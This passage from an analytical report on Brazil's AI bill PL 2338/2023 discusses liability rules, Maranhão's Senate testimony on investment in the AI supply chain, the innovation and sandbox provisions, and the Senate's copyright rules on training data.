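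The tumour case supports his view. The patient could probably sue the hospital and the software company under the consumer code without proving fault, and the judge could reverse the burden of proof on causation. An independent radiologist would still be liable only if at fault, because the Senate's version keeps special rules for particular defendants. Both results are clearer than under the original bill.

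Existing law is less helpful to people who are not clearly consumers. The exporter might have to prove that the translation company was at fault, unless the judge reversed the burden of proof. A job applicant rejected by a biased CV-screening program has more to lose from the change, because the original bill would have made both the supplier and the employer strictly liable. Under the Senate's version, she would probably have to persuade a judge that screening applicants is a risky activity under Article 927. Mulholland told the commission in 2022 that scholars had developed this rule extensively but courts had rarely applied it.

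## Investment and copyright: what Maranhão asked the Senate to change

At the Senate hearings of 17 October 2023 and 2 July 2024, Maranhão mainly argued that PL 2338/2023 lacked rules to attract investment in Brazilian AI. He mentioned copyright only briefly. The Senate later gave copyright its own section, which affects some of the investment he wanted.

### The supply-chain argument

In October, Maranhão told senators that foundation models had changed the structure of the AI market, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that other firms adapt to particular uses. Before these models, a company that wanted software to sort legal documents could collect its own data and train a specialised system. Now it often starts from a large model that someone else has built.

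By the July hearing, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), he was describing a supply chain with four stages:

1. energy;
2. data, expertise and computing power;
3. foundation models and generative AI;
4. applications.

He expected a country's economic success to depend on its place in this chain, and he did not want Brazil to work only at the last stage, applying models built abroad.

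He saw openings for Brazil at each of the first three stages. It could supply clean energy to AI companies worldwide. Its courts and its public health system, the SUS, hold large amounts of digital data that developers could use for training. Brazil could also lead in Portuguese-language models and perhaps extend them to Spanish and other Romance languages. He also considered the country advanced in medical image analysis.

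Some of these advantages are stronger than others. Foreign developers can also train on Portuguese text, and their models already work well in the language. Court and health records are harder for competitors to get, but health records are sensitive personal data, and Maranhão did not explain on what terms developers would have access to them. Clean energy could attract data centres without giving Brazil any part in building the models that run there.

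Cost is a bigger obstacle. Maranhão said in October that a large foundation model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. In July he drew on a presentation by Neumann of Assespro that gave more detailed figures. Training the first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cost $930, while Google's Gemini Ultra cost almost $200 million in 2023, and xAI was spending $1.8 billion on a single model. Neumann put the science ministry's budget for innovation projects that year at no more than 13 billion reais. At the exchange rate he used, the xAI model alone would have cost about three-quarters of that budget.

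Brazil's government therefore could not have funded a competitor to the largest models from that budget. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on specialised material, is much cheaper. In October, Maranhão had placed it at the same stage of the chain as building a foundation model. A legal or medical model adapted for Brazil would count as progress by that standard, although it would still depend on the underlying model's supplier.

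The technology-policy institute ITS Rio was more worried about who controls the chain. Its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), submitted to Eduardo Gomes, the CTIA's rapporteur, cited a warning from the British competition authority that firms with critical inputs could restrict access to protect themselves from rivals, and asked for a part of the law devoted to competition. Maranhão acknowledged the barriers to entry but proposed investment rather than competition rules. Both policies may be needed, since a subsidised Brazilian developer remains vulnerable if it has to rent computing power from a competitor.

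### The rules he proposed

Some of Maranhão's proposals would have removed legal obstacles. He said public bodies mostly developed AI systems internally because procurement rules were too inflexible for buying a solution to a specific problem. A court that wants software to group similar appeals, for example, may not know what is feasible until suppliers have experimented, so it cannot describe the finished product in a call for tenders. More flexible contracts would let it pay for the development work, and would give Brazilian firms a large customer.

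He also wanted to remove limits on cooperation between industry and universities, especially public ones. His model was Germany, where companies put money directly into universities, and he called this cooperation one of the keys to the country's modern manufacturing. Public-private partnerships would share the cost of building large, high-quality databases and foundation models.

Maranhão also proposed using existing public funds. He wanted to direct the National Fund for Scientific and Technological Development towards large AI projects in computing capacity, databases and the training of specialists. He suggested that the Diffuse Rights Fund, which serves interests the public holds in common, such as consumer protection, could pay for tools that help consumers who know less than the companies they deal with.

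### What the jurists left out

In July, Maranhão told senators that he had pressed the commission hard for a chapter on promoting and investing in AI, but that it had not included one. In October, he gave a less personal account, saying that the members had discussed the subject and even considered rules but had not put them in the bill. The two accounts are compatible, and his request for investment measures at the commission's first meeting gives them some support. However, he mentioned no disagreement when the commission approved its draft.

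The commission had a subgroup on measures to encourage innovation, and the original bill contains some. The main one, article 38, lets the authority authorise regulatory sandboxes for testing products. Maranhão's statement in July that the original bill had no rules on promotion was therefore too strong, and he had cited article 38 in October as a start. But a sandbox only makes experiments legally easier. It does not provide computers, data or money, so his complaint about investment was largely right.

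### From eleven measures to three

In July, Maranhão complained that the CTIA had retreated from its first drafts, which went further than the original bill. He said article 50 of a preliminary version had listed eleven measures to stimulate innovation, while article 54 of the then-current version had only three, which he summarised as basically sandboxes and resources for small and medium-sized firms. The committee had also dropped a provision directing the Diffuse Rights Fund towards AI, which he called a step backwards.

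The committee's June text supports his count but not his summary. Gomes (2024), in *Parecer*, listed three guidelines for public bodies, though in article 56:

- promoting innovation in industry, including through state purchases of innovative solutions and public-private partnerships;
- investing in research suited to Brazilian conditions, with attention to the country's technological autonomy and competitiveness;
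- financing scarce physical and technological resources for small and medium-sized firms, and for research centres that promote sustainable practices.

*Parecer* mentions procurement, partnerships and research, but only briefly. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) shows that Gomes changed his report on 18 June to accept more amendments, so Maranhão may have been reading a later wording. That might also explain the different article number. The innovation chapter in *Parecer* names neither of the two funds, which is consistent with Maranhão's complaint about the Diffuse Rights Fund. His own testimony is the only evidence that the earlier version contained the eleven measures and the fund.

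The cut probably mattered less than it appears from the numbers, because the detail that the committee had removed by June included nothing a company or university could have enforced. Maranhão conceded that the eleven measures had been mere guidelines, and he wanted rules that public bodies would have to apply. In May, ITS Rio thought that even the draft of 24 April contained almost nothing on ways to promote innovation and left most of the responsibility to the executive.

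The sandbox rule, by contrast, became stronger. In the April draft, as in the original bill, the authorities "may" authorise sandboxes. ITS Rio proposed making this a duty, as in the EU's AI Act, and letting the authorities start sandboxes on their own initiative. Gomes adopted both ideas in June, in similar wording. He also gave small firms and start-ups priority access and allowed the authority to reduce their regulatory costs. But he did not adopt ITS Rio's proposal that the authority guarantee funding for at least one sandbox. In July, Maranhão warned that sandboxes cost the administration money too.

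The text kept changing after he testified. Gomes presented additions on 4 July and again on 27 November, by which time senators had proposed 149 amendments, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). The last negotiations before the committee's vote on 5 December dealt with a separate dispute, reported by Brasil de Fato, over passages that required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation.

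The version that the full Senate passed five days later keeps sandboxes, general guidelines for promoting AI and special treatment for small companies. Maranhão got more than the original bill offered, but not the firm spending commitments he had asked for. The 2025 work plan of the Chamber of Deputies' special committee includes national competitiveness, AI infrastructure, the promotion of AI and sandboxes.

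### Rules without a budget

Maranhão wanted the innovation measures to be directly applicable or, failing that, to come with a deadline for the executive to issue detailed regulations. Some measures might not have worked without a budget, but Congress can make procurement contracts more flexible, or let companies invest in public university laboratories, without finding new money. These were his most practical proposals, and guidelines are a poor substitute for them, because a guideline in favour of innovative purchasing does not change the rules procurement officers must follow.

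Computing centres and large databases are different because they need funding, and the executive could issue its regulations by a deadline and still have nothing to spend. Directing the science fund towards AI would take money from other research unless the government also put more in. The rule would also need a minimum share or amount, since otherwise the fund could comply with a token grant. Maranhão suggested neither a figure nor a new source of revenue at the hearings. The Diffuse Rights Fund could pay for the consumer tools he described, which might be useful but would do little to bring Brazil into the market for foundation models.

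Defenders of the bill often replied to a different criticism, that regulation drives investment away. Bioni, speaking just before Maranhão in October 2023, said that innovation was more like a marathon than a 100-metre race, and that without basic guarantees people would lose trust in economic transactions and in the technology. In a July 2025 article, he, Mendes and Almeida also treated regulation as a way to promote innovation.

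At the July 2024 hearing, Guedes, like Mulholland in 2022, cited the consumer code as a law that had not held the country back. Rodrigo Badaró, speaking for the Brazilian bar association, thought regulation should come before investment. He said companies were already investing billions of dollars abroad and nothing in Brazil, and that the government would find it harder to put public money into an unregulated sector.

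Badaró's point is the most relevant to Maranhão because it concerns public investment. But governments fund research in many unregulated fields, so public investment hardly requires a regulatory law. Bioni's argument about trust is more plausible, although greater trust could lead Brazilian companies to buy more foreign AI. Bioni is answering people who want fewer duties, whereas Maranhão mainly asked at the hearings for additional rules, and a law could contain both the duties and those rules.

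The burden on small firms is still a reasonable concern. ITS Rio argued that large companies can spread the cost of compliance more easily, which gives successful start-ups a reason to sell to one. It also cited a federal audit court ruling suggesting that the two main AI bills could endanger efforts to promote innovation. Criticism continued after the Senate changed the bill. In May 2026 the business newspaper Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that, if the Chamber left the bill as it was, it could create uncertainty instead of the predictability it promised.

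### Copyright

In his clearest statement on copyright, Maranhão told senators in October 2023 that the law should not settle in advance who, if anyone, is the author of an AI-generated work. He said the issue was extremely complex under existing copyright law and that legislators should wait for the courts to work through it. He did not consider the question crucial to the bill.

The larger dispute was over whether developers may train AI on protected works without permission or payment. The *New York Times* raised it in its lawsuit against OpenAI in December 2023, and Maranhão wrote about the case in JOTA the following month. His view on authorship and the doubts about private rights that he expressed in later slides don't show whether he thought developers should pay for training material.

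The original bill's only article on copyright allowed research institutions, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries to copy works for automated analysis under certain conditions. Gomes replaced it in June 2024 with a section of six articles. Developers would have to disclose the protected works they had trained on, and owners could forbid the use of their works outside the exceptions. Only developers of commercial systems would have to pay owners, and a sandbox would test how to calculate the payment, taking into account the developer's economic power and how much of the content it had used. Foreign owners living abroad would be paid only if their country gave Brazilians equivalent protection.

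Another article would make it a competition offence to punish owners for using these rights. If a publisher refused to let a company train on its articles, for example, the company could not retaliate by pushing the publisher down in its search results.

Artur Romeu of Reporters Without Borders welcomed the section at the July hearing. He said that AI companies had already taken most of the world's digital journalism to train their models, and that their chatbots could now draw readers away from the outlets that produced it. Maranhão spoke later at the same hearing and did not mention copyright. The version that the Senate passed in December kept the duty to disclose, the owner's right to refuse, and payment for commercial use.

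The six articles in the June draft don't specify who is the author of AI output, which leaves the matter to the courts, as Maranhão had recommended. The draft's rules on training suit his investment plans less well. The exception for research covers only non-commercial work and excludes institutions that a for-profit AI company controls or is affiliated with. If a public university and a company trained a Portuguese legal model together to sell it, they would probably fall outside the exception. They would have to leave out works whose owners refused and pay for the other protected works they used, which would raise the cost of the kind of partnership he wanted the law to encourage.
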